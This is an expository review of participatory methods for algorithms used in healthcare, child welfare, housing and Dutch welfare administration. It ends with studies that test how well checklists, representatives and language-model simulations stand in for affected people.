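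The project began at the Data for Black Lives conference in January 2019, where 70 people attended a workshop on system dynamics. For those who wanted to continue, the organisers held four monthly 90-minute video calls between September 2019 and January 2020. On the first call they showed a diagram based on news stories about biased medical algorithms and asked for criticism. On the second they introduced stocks and flows, on the third they presented a working simulation, and on the fourth they tested policies in it. Between calls, the three organisers met separately to revise the model, using the discussion from the calls and comments from an online message board.

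The organisers had taken their reference mode (the trend that the model should explain) from the news coverage. It was how accurately an algorithm detects an illness. On the first call, participants replaced it with the share of people developing the illness who get effective treatment. The model therefore had to include insurance, waiting times and whether a patient comes back after a wrong result, as well as the supply of training data, which is nearly all that a model of accuracy needs.

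Participants also talked about trust in medical care, which affects whether people go for screening, accept treatment or ask for a second opinion. The organisers modelled trust using two stocks of memory, one of successful treatments and one of deaths that people blame on poor care. Trust depends partly on the share of remembered experiences that are good. Participants said from their own experience that bad events stay with people longer, so in the model the memory of a success takes five years to fade and the memory of a death takes ten.

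If doctors successfully treat 100 people a year while another 50 die, and good memories last 5 years and bad ones 10, the stocks eventually settle at 100 × 5 = 500 good memories and 50 × 10 = 500 bad ones. Half of what people remember is then bad, even though two thirds of cases went well. In the model, Black Americans also start with more remembered deaths and less trust. The group agreed that abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, had not reduced white Americans' trust in the same way.

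The organisers then simulated 20 years. When they raised the screening rate by 15% in year five, the share of Black Americans who got treatment rose by only about 2%. Neither the algorithm nor access to treatment had improved, so some of the extra people screened got a false all-clear and later died, which added to the remembered deaths. A campaign to publicise successful treatment, which made good memories last eight years instead of five, did slightly better over 20 years. Its advantage was clearer over 40 years, with 5% more Black Americans treated.

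These figures are not forecasts, because the illness is generic and the organisers used published data for the model's values only where they could find it. Still, the simulation gives a reason to doubt that more screening is enough, and a developer could check this against real records.

### Missed illnesses that never come to light

In the simulation, the algorithm appeared to perform better for Black Americans, even though the organisers had set it to perform worse for them. A clinic discovers that it missed an illness only if the patient returns when the symptoms get worse. Black patients in the model have less trust in medical care, so fewer of them return and more of the algorithm's mistakes go undiscovered.

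In a simplified version, let s be the share of illnesses that the algorithm detects and f the share of missed patients who come back. The detection rate that the clinic sees is

s / (s + (1 − s) f)

This is higher than s whenever f is below 1. The invented figures in the table show how the order of two groups can reverse.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people screened | 100 | 100 |
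| Illnesses detected | 80 | 70 |
| Illnesses missed | 20 | 30 |
| Missed patients who return | 16 | 9 |
| True detection rate | 80% | 70% |
| Detection rate the clinic sees | 80 / 96 = 83% | 70 / 79 = 89% |

A developer who follows the usual advice to check performance separately for each group would conclude that white patients need the improvement. Kuhlberg and colleagues simulated a developer who keeps collecting training data for each group until the algorithm looks good enough for that group. Collection stopped too early for Black patients, and the policy did less good than one that used the average across both groups.

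Medical statisticians already know this distortion as verification bias, so a developer could learn of it without a workshop. But the discussions about trust helped explain why one group's errors would stay hidden more often than another's, which is the kind of causal theory Martin and colleagues expect outsiders to supply.

However, the evidence that outsiders supplied it is thin. Eight people took part, and all but one joined no more than three calls. They worked in education, environmental justice, youth development, government, public health and technology, and had all signed up through a conference about data. The organisers did not record their race. The participants were probably better prepared than most patients to criticise a diagram. The organisers did the modelling between calls, so probably not many participants could have built the next model alone.

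The project had no product to change. Sympathetic organisers sketched the makers' version of the problem to provoke discussion, and a real diagnostics company might have started with a different one. Kuhlberg and colleagues themselves doubt that developers usually check how an algorithm performs after release.

### Parents and caseworkers who did not want risk scores

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked about risk scores already in use, like Allegheny County's, which help agencies decide which families to investigate. They held seven online workshops with 35 participants in all, four to seven in each. Fourteen were parents affected by the child welfare system, and 20 had worked or trained in child social work, with some people in both groups. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California.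 Only one had grown up in foster care, and the researchers excluded anyone under 18.

Each workshop lasted about 90 minutes. The researchers spent ten minutes explaining how the scores work, then led an hour-long discussion of what an ideal child protection system would achieve, the advantages and drawbacks of the scores, and how workers should intervene in families. In the last 20 minutes, each participant wrote down at least four ideas for change and shared two, and the group made a joint list that members didn't have to agree on. Two workshops were for parents only, and leaders of a parents' organisation helped run them.

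Agencies usually say they adopt these scores because overworked staff make inconsistent or biased decisions. Most participants thought the larger problem was that agencies punish families who need support. A caseworker compared the $300 to $400 a month that a mother on welfare receives in California with the $1,000 or more that her county pays a foster parent. If poverty causes much of what agencies call neglect, as many participants believed, choosing more accurately whom to investigate does not address the cause.

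Participants also read the data differently. A model may rate a family as dangerous because it has six earlier cases. The director of a private agency, who had been in foster care, said six cases mean the system failed to help six times: "It's measuring the system." The makers had partly reached this view on their own. In a review of research on these tools, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that the first version of its score predicted both new reports and removals of children. Later versions stopped predicting new reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

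Some participants proposed different tools. One would evaluate agencies, caseworkers and foster homes instead of parents. Another would advise people legally required to report suspected abuse, such as teachers, on when not to report a family and where else to send it for help. Other participants wanted smaller caseloads, better training, changes in the law or direct payments to families. Some suggested using predictions to offer services, while others feared that families would then avoid asking for help, because contact with services can lead to a report.

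Participants disagreed most about whether to abolish the child welfare system. Four caseworkers and other professionals in one workshop all favoured abolition, while several parents who had been very critical of the system wanted to shrink and reform it. One parent wanted to keep the system but abolish the scores, and two of the professionals wanted the reverse. An agency that consulted only one representative of "the community" could have heard any one of these views.

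Of the 32 people who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that predictive tools would lead to better outcomes, eight were neutral and five agreed. Stapleton and colleagues write that the workshops did not significantly change participants' views, but they report in their appendix that 19 people moved from neutral to disagreement on this question. If these are the same 19, nobody had disagreed before the workshops. Those who moved may have formed an opinion once they understood the tools, or gone along with a critical group. Either way, the workshops partly shaped the result, and the same people might have answered differently after a presentation by the county.

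The researchers worked independently of any agency so that they could ask whether the scores should exist at all. They acknowledge that, as a result, agencies have no reason to listen to them. As far as the evidence shows, no product changed because of the work. The Allegheny department did reply in its 2024 review, saying that the participants' concerns "did not appear justified" and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on racial gaps.

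### Comic strips about a housing waiting list

A workshop on whether a tool should exist may never reach the details of how it works. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) wanted criticism on both questions. They studied a system that a US county uses to decide who gets scarce supportive housing. They gave the system a pseudonym, but the county documents they cite are about the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which Allegheny County introduced in August 2020.

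At the time of the study, the system used county records to predict whether an applicant who stayed homeless for the next year would have four or more emergency room visits, a psychiatric ward stay paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or a jail booking. It combined the three predictions into a score from 1 to 10, and applicants with higher scores had a better chance of getting housing. The housing that became available each year was enough for fewer than half of the people who needed it.

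The researchers used comicboarding, in which people complete an unfinished comic strip. This method suits people who have difficulty reading or no practice at brainstorming. The researchers drew eight strips, one for each part of an AI system: problem formulation, task definition, data, model, training, testing, deployment and feedback. They used the strip on the model, for example, to ask what the computer should predict to tell who is at risk of harm on the street.

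A session covered each part in the same way:

1. The participant read the opening panels, which set up a design decision.
2. The next panel was blank, and the participant said what the designers should do.
3. The researcher shared some earlier participants' answers, without names, and asked for a response.
4. The last panel revealed what the county had actually done, and the participant compared the two.

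The strip on problem formulation came at the end, when participants understood the system better, and its last panel was left open-ended. Every session was one-to-one, so an applicant did not have to criticise the county in front of its staff. The strips followed a character of unstated gender, which let people talk about homelessness without having to talk about themselves.

Twenty-one people took part: 12 who were or had been homeless, five from non-profit services and four county outreach workers. The outreach workers used the tool, and the applicants were its decision subjects. Some applicants objected to ranking people at all because they believed everyone has a right to housing. Many others accepted that the county had to set priorities but objected to its proxy labels. A formerly homeless man said the county seemed to put people who cause problems for others ahead of people who are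 suffering themselves. A service provider thought the labels measured "financial cost to systems that have power" more than harm to people.

Participants explained why the labels could misstate a person's need. An outreach worker described someone who went to the emergency room every week, then stopped because he had moved into a tent. His health was probably worse, but his records would make it look better. The formerly homeless man had once left a hospital in pain after staff searched him three times, so his record would understate his need as well. Another provider argued that a 25-year-old woman in her first days on the street could be in more danger than a man who had lived there for years, yet would score close to zero.

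These objections are relevant to the health care algorithm that used cost to measure need. It was unclear whether patients would have objected to that label if someone had told them about it. Kuo and colleagues' participants, most of whom had no technical training, found much the same fault in a similar set of labels in sessions averaging 108 minutes. This is the best evidence in the four projects that affected people can criticise a proxy label if someone explains it.

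The evidence has limits. The strips were designed to invite criticism. The researchers also did not ask data scientists to review the same labels, so participants may have noticed nothing that specialists would have missed. Some of the most useful examples came from outreach workers, whom a county could consult as ordinary users, but this county had not been doing so. Workers said they had little say once the tool was running, and one reported that the developers had told his supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage".

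The county had consulted some applicants. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020) describes five groups that discussed the old assessment and the proposed changes before the launch. Workers and providers remembered early sessions of this kind, but no follow-up. One provider said that under the previous questionnaire, they could suggest new questions at least once a year.

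### What the county changed in its housing score

Some of the service providers contacted the county after the sessions. In autumn 2024, about a year and a half after the study appeared, the county began to update the model. *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes the new version, which also predicts whether an applicant will be homeless in the following year. This prediction makes up half of the score. The predictions of emergency visits, psychiatric stays and jail bookings remain, and each makes up a sixth.

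The old score was poor at identifying people who would stay homeless. Given one applicant who was homeless in the following year and one who was not, it ranked the first higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The new score does so 68% of the time. If the goal is to find people who will stay homeless, the participants were right to suspect that the tool measured the wrong thing.

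The participants may not have caused the change. The county says it wanted to improve the model's performance, and that it added homelessness to the model because supportive housing prevents homelessness. The report does not mention the participants' criticism. An analyst could have reached the same conclusion by asking what the housing was for. Emails or minutes from 2024 could show whether anyone in the county had the comic strips in mind.

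The update also doesn't address their main objection. It counts people as homeless if they use a shelter or have contact with street outreach, so it still depends on contact with services. Someone who avoids both, or who stays with a violent partner because she has nowhere else to go, counts as not homeless. Under the new model, the share of women among single applicants with the top score falls from 30% to 23%. The county explains that men in its data had a 38% risk of homelessness within a year and women 26%. That difference may be real, but part of it could arise because shelters and outreach teams see less of women's homelessness. The new score may therefore be no better for the 25-year-old woman the provider worried about.

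### Hazards that a Dutch public register did not show

Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use so that the public can hold them to account. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined one city's entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data, so the study is about machine learning only by analogy, but the same questions about errors and complaints arise for a score from a machine learning model.

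Eight people took part: four city employees, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates between residents and the city, and two staff of civil society organisations. The study had five stages:

1. The researchers interviewed the city employees.
2. They drew a first map of the people, rules and checks around Avola, using the register and other documents.
3. The ombudsman's staff and the civil society staff discussed the register in a workshop.
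4. Six of the eight annotated the map in one of two three-hour workshops. After a short introduction they worked alone for 40 minutes with a list of 11 questions, then compared notes for another 40.
5. The researchers combined the six maps and used them in a safety analysis.

The analysis uses a method from industries such as aviation. An analyst names a loss to prevent, maps who controls what and who reports to whom, looks for actions that would be unsafe in bad conditions, and works out how those actions could lead to the loss. One loss in this analysis was the wrongful refusal of benefits. The register presents the caseworker, who makes the final decision, as a safeguard against wrongful refusals. An ombudsman's researcher pointed out that the personal data Avola checks might be out of date. A legal adviser from a civil society group said that the register could not show the conditions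 in which caseworkers decide. If caseworkers are short of time and have to justify every departure from Avola's advice, they may approve a refusal based on an old address.

The applicant could then complain. But if the city handles complaints one at a time and never looks for patterns, nobody asks the developer to correct the error, and it affects the next applicant too. The register recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effect on fundamental rights, but not what the city had found. When the researchers obtained the assessment, it gave no error rate and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, so an ombudsman or a court would have little evidence to use.

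These are scenarios, and de Troya and colleagues do not report that any of them has happened. Participants did not supply all of them, since the researchers learned of the missing error rates only because the city shared its documents. Participants contributed most clearly to the scenarios about out-of-date data, pressure on caseworkers and doubts about complaints.

No benefit claimants or developers took part. The researchers chose intermediaries because they have the expertise to press a complaint on a claimant's behalf. But the ombudsman's staff added the least to the map and questioned its value. One of them observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. A claimant might have said that the problem was a month without rent money, which the map had no place for. The study reports no change to Avola or to the register.

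### What the workshops cost and whom they could influence

| Study | Participants | Time with participants | Payment per person | Link to the product's owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhlberg and colleagues | 8 | Four 90-minute group calls | Not stated | None, as there was no product |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 35 | One 90-minute workshop each | $50 | None, by choice |
| Kuo and colleagues | 21 | One session each, 108 minutes on average | $60 | County checked the strips and helped to recruit |
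| De Troya and colleagues | 8 | Interviews or a first workshop, then three hours of mapping for six people | Not stated | City supplied staff and documents |

At these rates, Stapleton and colleagues spent about $1,750 on their participants and Kuo and colleagues $1,260. By comparison, Allegheny County paid the developers of its child welfare score more than $1 million, according to Stapleton and colleagues. Most of the cost of a workshop is skilled labour. Kuo and colleagues had to turn long technical reports into comic strips, recruit participants through trusted outreach workers, and analyse about 38 hours of recordings. *The urban right to AI* lists training, facilitation and translation among the continuing costs of such projects. A vendor already has the technical knowledge, so it could prepare the strips for less, although participants might be warier of speaking to a vendor.

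The methods also suit different purposes. Comic strips are the most direct way to get opinions on a particular label or data source. Simulations are better suited to effects that build up over years, such as lost trust. Open discussion gives people the most room to reject the makers' version of the problem, but it produces little that a designer can turn into specifications. A safety map is best for tracing what happens after a mistake. A county with the money for two of these could reasonably hold an open discussion before it chooses a product, then use comic strips once it has a proposed label to show people. Kuo and colleagues likewise recommend using their method before deployment, because developers who have already spent heavily on a system tend to accept only small changes.

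None of the methods gave participants influence by itself. A link to the product's owner gives researchers better information and someone to report to, but it can also narrow what they ask and make participants suspicious. Even in the child welfare workshops, which had no such link, one participant wondered whether the tools' inventors were running the study to prepare answers to their critics. A county could avoid some of these problems by paying an independent group to run the sessions and promising in advance to publish a reply to each recommendation, including its reasons for any it rejects.

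### When the answer is "do not build it"

Some participants in these studies did not want a better version of the product. Researchers can record that answer only if their method allows for it. The child welfare workshops allowed for it because the researchers asked whether agencies should use risk prediction at all. The comic strips partly allowed for it through the open panel on problem formulation. The Dutch worksheet included a question about what was missing from the map of Avola, but none about whether the city should use it. In community-based system dynamics, a group could find that the most effective policy does not involve an algorithm, but only if the modellers are willing to test such policies.

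*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes workshops in which groups could reject a proposed police use of AI outright. They marked each use green (low risk), amber (acceptable in specific conditions) or red ("unacceptable risk, do not deploy"), and gave their reasons. The researchers later converted green to 1, amber to 3 and red to 5. The numbers make uses easier to compare, but a police force should not average them to make a decision. If three groups choose green and one chooses red, the average is 2, which looks like mild concern even though one group rejected the use.

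Refusal is simpler for users. In *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), a study of an AI tool that helps small businesses write plans, only 30 of 48 users agreed to share their data, and some declined to use the AI for particular tasks. Each user could refuse without affecting the others. A parent cannot opt out of a child welfare score in the same way, because the agency's staff run the scoring tool. Decision subjects and other peripheral stakeholders usually have to refuse collectively, and somebody with authority over the product has to honour the refusal.

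In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm for predicting which children might enter the juvenile justice system. They blocked it through political pressure, without a design workshop. *The urban right to AI* argues that participation needs formal rights of audit, refusal and revision to prevent organisers from co-opting it. Anyone drafting a right to refuse would have to specify who holds it, since the parents, caseworkers and administrators in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops would not have voted the same way.

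An early refusal costs the makers least, but *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) points out that people find it hard to judge a system's effects during design, because many appear only after long use. By the time people can see the harm, the agency has paid for the system and trained its staff. One answer is to ask people more than once. *Power to the People?* suggests that organisers consider whether participants can influence decisions from earlier phases, and whether they can refuse to take part without harm to themselves or their communities. For a parent with an open case, refusing without harm may be the harder condition to meet.

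### The agencies' reply: people also make harmful decisions alone

Agencies answer that if a tool is refused, someone still has to decide which families to investigate and who gets a flat. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with two outside ethicists that, given the accuracy of its child welfare tool, not using it would raise "significant ethical issues".

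According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services review of 2024, before the tool was introduced, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here seems to mean the tool's own score, which estimates whether a judge will order a child's removal within two years. A screener who investigated a low-scoring family may have heard something on the phone that was not in the records. The figures show that staff and the score disagreed, but they are weaker evidence that the staff were wrong.

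The evidence on race is stronger. The review cites a study in which, among the highest-risk reports, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the tool came into use. It also cites a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, where the gap in investigations halved. Many of Stapleton and colleagues' participants had expected such tools to preserve racial bias or make it worse. These findings give the county a good answer to that concern, although Stapleton and colleagues cite other research suggesting that scores built on public service records may lead to closer surveillance of Black families.

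A smaller racial gap does not address the concern of participants who think that agencies investigate too many families of every race. It also does not fix errors that a tool may repeat. A wrong entry in the records may raise a family's score every time somebody reports the family, whereas a screener's bad guess affects only one report. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reports that their audit of the Allegheny tool found no mechanism for amending past data.

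The agency's case against refusal is easier to make in housing. The questionnaire that the Allegheny score replaced asked applicants whether they had exchanged sex for money or run drugs for someone, and the county worried that such questions would make people relive traumatic events. Research had also found racial bias in the questionnaire. Without the score, the county would still have had more applicants than homes, and might have gone back to the questionnaire. The county needs some way to choose among applicants until there are enough homes, though an applicant who says that everyone should have one is right that ranking does not create any.

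The two sides disagree partly because agencies compare a score with the same staff working without one, while many of the participants compared it with smaller caseloads, better training or money for families. Cost alone does not show that the participants' alternatives are better. A million dollars would give 83 families $1,000 a month for one year, while the Allegheny tool has informed decisions on hotline reports for ten years, though with further spending on training and upkeep. But none of the studies in the county's review tested those alternatives, so the agencies' evidence does not show that the score is better either. A county could test one of them by reducing caseloads in some intake teams, giving others the score, and comparing how many families each investigates and how many children later come to harm.

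## Tests of checklists, representatives and language models as substitutes

Consulting people directly gets harder as a product spreads. The United States has about 3,100 counties. If a vendor sold its pretrial score to all of them and held 20 sessions in each, like the comic-strip sessions on housing, it would have to run 62,000 sessions. Paying $60 a person would cost about $3.7 million, which a large company could afford, but the sessions would also produce more than 110,000 hours of recordings. A lab that sells a general-purpose language model around the world doesn't know which places to visit. Ziems and colleagues admit that naming every indirect stakeholder of such a model "can seem like an intractable problem".

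Sampling solves part of this, because a vendor does not need to visit every county. It would probably hear most of the common complaints in ten well-chosen ones. But a vendor cannot sample a group it has not thought of, and a small vendor may not pay to visit even ten counties.

Makers therefore use substitutes. They work through checklists or cards that prompt them to think about who may be affected. They talk to representatives, such as an advocacy group or an ombudsman, instead of the people themselves. Some also ask a language model to list stakeholders, imagine harms or answer questions in the voice of an affected group.

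### Filling in a matrix

A card or checklist item might read "Who has to live with a wrong result?" and leave the team to answer. An ethical matrix adds some structure, with people in the rows, design choices or known faults in the columns, and a concern in each cell. Ethicists first used such matrices to assess biotechnology in food production. In a matrix for the pretrial score, the cell for "defendant's child" and "low cut-off for high risk" might contain "a month without a parent". The team reconsiders any cell left empty.

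*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper on responsible AI (RAI), describes an abundance of templates, checklists and impact assessments. Their main weakness is that the people who fill them in are usually the same people who overlooked a group. Even a conscientious team can complete a form and still miss problems that arise in use. *NeuroDivSim* (2026), a paper on interface design for people who think in different ways, cites research in which judgements based on guidelines did not always match the problems that disabled users had.

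### ECHO: a language model and 251 students

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, combined an ethical matrix with a language model and human judges. They wanted to help developers predict which harms might follow from which kind of bias, while there was still time to change the design. They applied the method to AI for disease diagnosis and for hiring:

1. The researchers gave GPT-4 a sample list of stakeholders for a loan application, and GPT-4 produced lists for diagnosis and hiring. The researchers cut each list to four.
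2. GPT-4 drafted scenarios in which a system shows one of five kinds of bias, each ending with a question from one stakeholder's point of view. Two uses, five biases and four stakeholders made 40 scenarios.
3. Students read two scenarios each and chose up to two harms from a fixed list. GPT-4 answered the same questions for every scenario.
4. The researchers entered a harm in the matrix if at least half of the answers included it. If no harm reached half, they entered the most common one.

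The method divides stakeholders into active ones, who specify, build, deploy or operate a system, and passive ones, who may be substantially affected by it but do not contribute to it. A defendant and a defendant's child would both be passive. For diagnosis, the final four stakeholders were patients, marginalised patient groups, developers and the healthcare institution.

The 251 students came from two European universities. Most studied computer science or a related subject, and all attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm first. The table gives their most common answers for diagnosis.

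| Bias in the system | Harm to a patient | Harm to the patient's social group | Harm to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation: training data leave people out | Health and well-being (60%) | Stereotyping (67%) | Health and well-being (67%) |
| Measurement: a poor proxy | Health and well-being (63%) | Stereotyping (79%) | Health and well-being (56%) |
| Algorithmic: a model too simple for the task | Health and well-being (80%) | Stereotyping (67%) | Loss of a service or benefit (53%) |
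| Evaluation: unrepresentative test data | Health and well-being, lost opportunity (56% each) | Alienation (44%) | Extra work (53%) |
| Deployment: use in the wrong setting | Health and well-being (47%) | Stereotyping (42%) | Alienation, health and well-being, loss of control (44% each) |

In hiring, the most commonly named harm to applicants was a lost opportunity. These answers are sensible but mostly predictable. They also show only how many people named a harm, not how severe it would be. When the training data left people out, slightly more students named harm to the developer's health and well-being than to the patient's. Tantalaki and colleagues interpret the developer's harm as psychological strain, which is much less serious than a missed disease.

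The researchers tested whether the mix of harms changed with the type of bias. It clearly did for marginalised patient groups (p = 0.001). Four of the other seven tests gave p-values between 0.07 and 0.10, which the researchers treated as tentative support. Each scenario had only about 16 answers, so individual results can be odd. For example, the final matrix for hiring links unrepresentative training data to "technology-facilitated violence" against developers (p = 0.004), although only about two people (12% of answers) included that harm. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that students sometimes chose it when a scenario contained no violence.

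The students were not answering as patients, so the results do not show what patients would have said. The researchers also pooled GPT-4's answers with the students' and did not compare the two.

For peripheral stakeholders, how the list was shortened may matter more than the statistics. GPT-4 at first produced many candidate roles, but the final four for each use include no relatives. A language model can produce a long list in seconds, but someone still has to decide which roles to keep, and it is easy to cut relatives such as a patient's daughter.

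The scenarios also included information that real developers may lack. Using cost to measure medical need is a measurement bias, and 63% of the students recognised that such a bias could damage a patient's health. But the scenario had already described cost as a poor proxy, while Optum's developers would first have had to suspect that their own label was flawed.

### Tools that suggest harms to developers

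*RiskLens* (2026) describes several other tools that work with a description of the product. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of how a system's failures could harm particular stakeholders. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories of the European Union's AI Act. Farsight takes the prompt that a developer is writing for an AI application, finds past incident reports with similar wording, and suggests uses, stakeholders and harms that the developer can edit. *RiskLens* itself ranks past incidents by how closely their technical and practical features match those of the new product.

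Past incidents have an advantage over invented ones because the harm really occurred. But incident databases seldom record harms to households, so a tool that searches them for incidents relevant to a pretrial risk score will more easily find a wrongful arrest than a child's month in foster care while a parent was detained.

Less is known about how such tools affect the people who use them. In *Auto-Generating Personas from User Reviews in VR App Stores* (2026), 24 undergraduates on a virtual reality course used a system that turned app reviews into personas of disabled users. The students reported more empathic understanding of disabled people. They scored lower when they had to gather survey data and build the personas themselves, which suggests that a ready-made persona can be more vivid than a student's own research.

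But designers can feel that they understand disabled users without actually understanding them. The paper warns that designers who over-identify with these users may misread what they need. It recommends a comparison with interviewing disabled people but does not make one. To better test the tools that list harms, researchers could give some product teams a generated list, have others interview affected people, and record which harms each team found and which design choices it changed.

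### When somebody else speaks for the group

Representatives have knowledge that checklists don't contain. Staff at a public defender's office have dealt with thousands of defendants and know which complaints recur. They can read a technical document, attend meetings over several years and criticise the county without risking a relative's case. For small children and people with severe dementia, a representative may be the only option.

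However, representatives can be wrong about what people want. Food charity staff in Pittsburgh believed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, until the volunteers' own answers showed otherwise. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) describes a more serious example: autistic people often want accommodations and less stigma, but these preferences have lost out to the medical treatment that caretakers and relatives may favour. A defendant and his mother might similarly disagree over whether he should have to live at her house as a condition of release.

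Organisations also hear from only some of the people affected, such as those who seek help from an advocacy group or complain to an ombudsman. In the Dutch mapping study, the ombudsman's staff added less to the map than the other participants did. That may reflect the exercise more than the staff, but it is a reason not to assume that an official intermediary will know the details.

Researchers could measure a representative's accuracy with a fairly small survey. For example, they could ask a families' organisation to predict what share of its members would prefer court reminders to a risk score, then ask 200 members which they prefer. None of the studies discussed so far did this, so the case for representatives as a source of knowledge rests mostly on common sense and anecdote.

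Representatives have some power to make a company respond, which a card or a language model lacks. Civil rights groups joined the parents who stopped Boston's timetable, and the Institute for Justice took Pasco's sheriff to court. An organisation can apply such pressure even when it describes its members' views imperfectly.

### Outsiders' imitations of a group

A language model can also answer questions as if it belonged to a group. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 3,200 participants with 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability, answered open questions. Some described their own views or experience, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then prompted four models from 2023 to answer as a member of each group, and collected 100 answers per model for each identity and question. They counted it as misportrayal if a model's answers were closer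 to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. The researchers compared the answers on six measures for each of the four models, giving 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, this resemblance to imitations was also common for women and for people under 27, but less so for White people. GPT-4's answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

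Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Online text rarely includes its author's identity, and when it names a group, the author may well be an outsider. By this reasoning, a model would learn about prisoners' families partly from journalists, lawyers and television writers. A vendor that asked the model to speak as a defendant's sister could get back what people like the vendor already imagine she would say.

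The researchers also found that all four models flattened groups, giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three of them in 100 attempts. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not fix this. GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

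Their explanation for flattening is less convincing. They blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, for rewarding the likeliest text. Suppose 70% of a group would answer yes and 30% no, and let q be the probability that the model gives to yes. The expected loss is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, so the objective rewards a model for matching the group's disagreement. Later training, which teaches models to be agreeable and consistent, seems a more likely cause, and Wang and colleagues suspect it is the cause in the GPT models. If so, the problem might be easier to fix than they expect.

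Flattening differences of opinion would be a serious fault in the pretrial case because families disagree. One relative may want the defendant home at once, while another, whom he has threatened, wants him kept in jail. If the simulated family always asked for release, the designers would miss the second relative's view.

### Do newer models do better?

The four models are now old, so tests from 2026 are more relevant. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. When prompted to answer as members of a particular group, the models were less accurate than if they had given every group the survey's average answer. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions, their answers also didn't show real differences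 in how groups described their access to services. Patients might have contributed knowledge of such differences to the health care algorithm, where unequal access made cost a bad measure of need.

American pollsters found a similar pattern. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of "digital twins", models that imitate particular individuals, estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Black adults and Republicans. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026), by contrast, found that models kept differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitude, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin.

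These findings need not conflict, since Ratto saw both errors, depending on the topic. Together they make it hard to correct a model's answers with a simple adjustment, because a designer would need to know whether the model had exaggerated or understated a particular difference. Finding out would usually mean asking the people concerned.

### How many real people a simulation is worth

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, expressed models' accuracy in a more practical unit. A model is worth r respondents if its estimates of how a population answers are as accurate, on average, as a poll of r people chosen at random:

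r = V / G

Here G is the model's average squared error, summed over the answer options, and V is the average variance of one person's answer. For a single question, V is the sum of θ(1 − θ) over the options, where θ is the true share of people choosing each option. If a question splits the public 60 to 40, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If a model is typically wrong by 10 percentage points on each option, G is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the model is worth 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 people.

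Across 961 questions from older surveys, 16 models were worth between 6 and 23 people, and the best was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On 250 new poll questions, which the models could not have seen in training, the range was 7 to 49, mainly because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe. Even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 people on three sets of questions covering populations with less presence online. So the models are weakest in some of the places where a global company would find it hardest to hold workshops.

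Asking several models barely helps, because they make many of the same mistakes. All 16 together were only as informative as asking 25 people. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. If a team asks three chatbots what families think and all three agree, that is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

Real answers help much more. The researchers asked models to estimate how 20 demographic and political groups would answer questions from a weekly American poll:

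| Source of the estimate | Worth, in members of the group |
|---|---|
| The poll's overall result, used for every group | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 with no poll results | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 given the overall result | 163 |

The second row seems to contradict Ratto, who found the average more accurate than the models. The choice of groups probably explains most of the discrepancy. Supporters of different parties disagree widely, so an overall average describes them badly. For men and women, whose views are usually close to the average, the overall result was as informative as surveying 179 people, compared with 34 for the best model that wasn't given that result.

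On questions like these, the best model would estimate percentages better than a poll of 12 people. Twelve interviews can still be more useful to a designer, because participants explain their answers and mention things nobody asked about. One housing applicant explained why a hospital visit that ended early made his record misleading, which percentages would not have revealed. The polls also don't cover groups such as relatives of people in pretrial detention, so how useful a model would be for that group is unknown. Bang and colleagues advise keeping full human samples for underrepresented populations and for single questions with high stakes.

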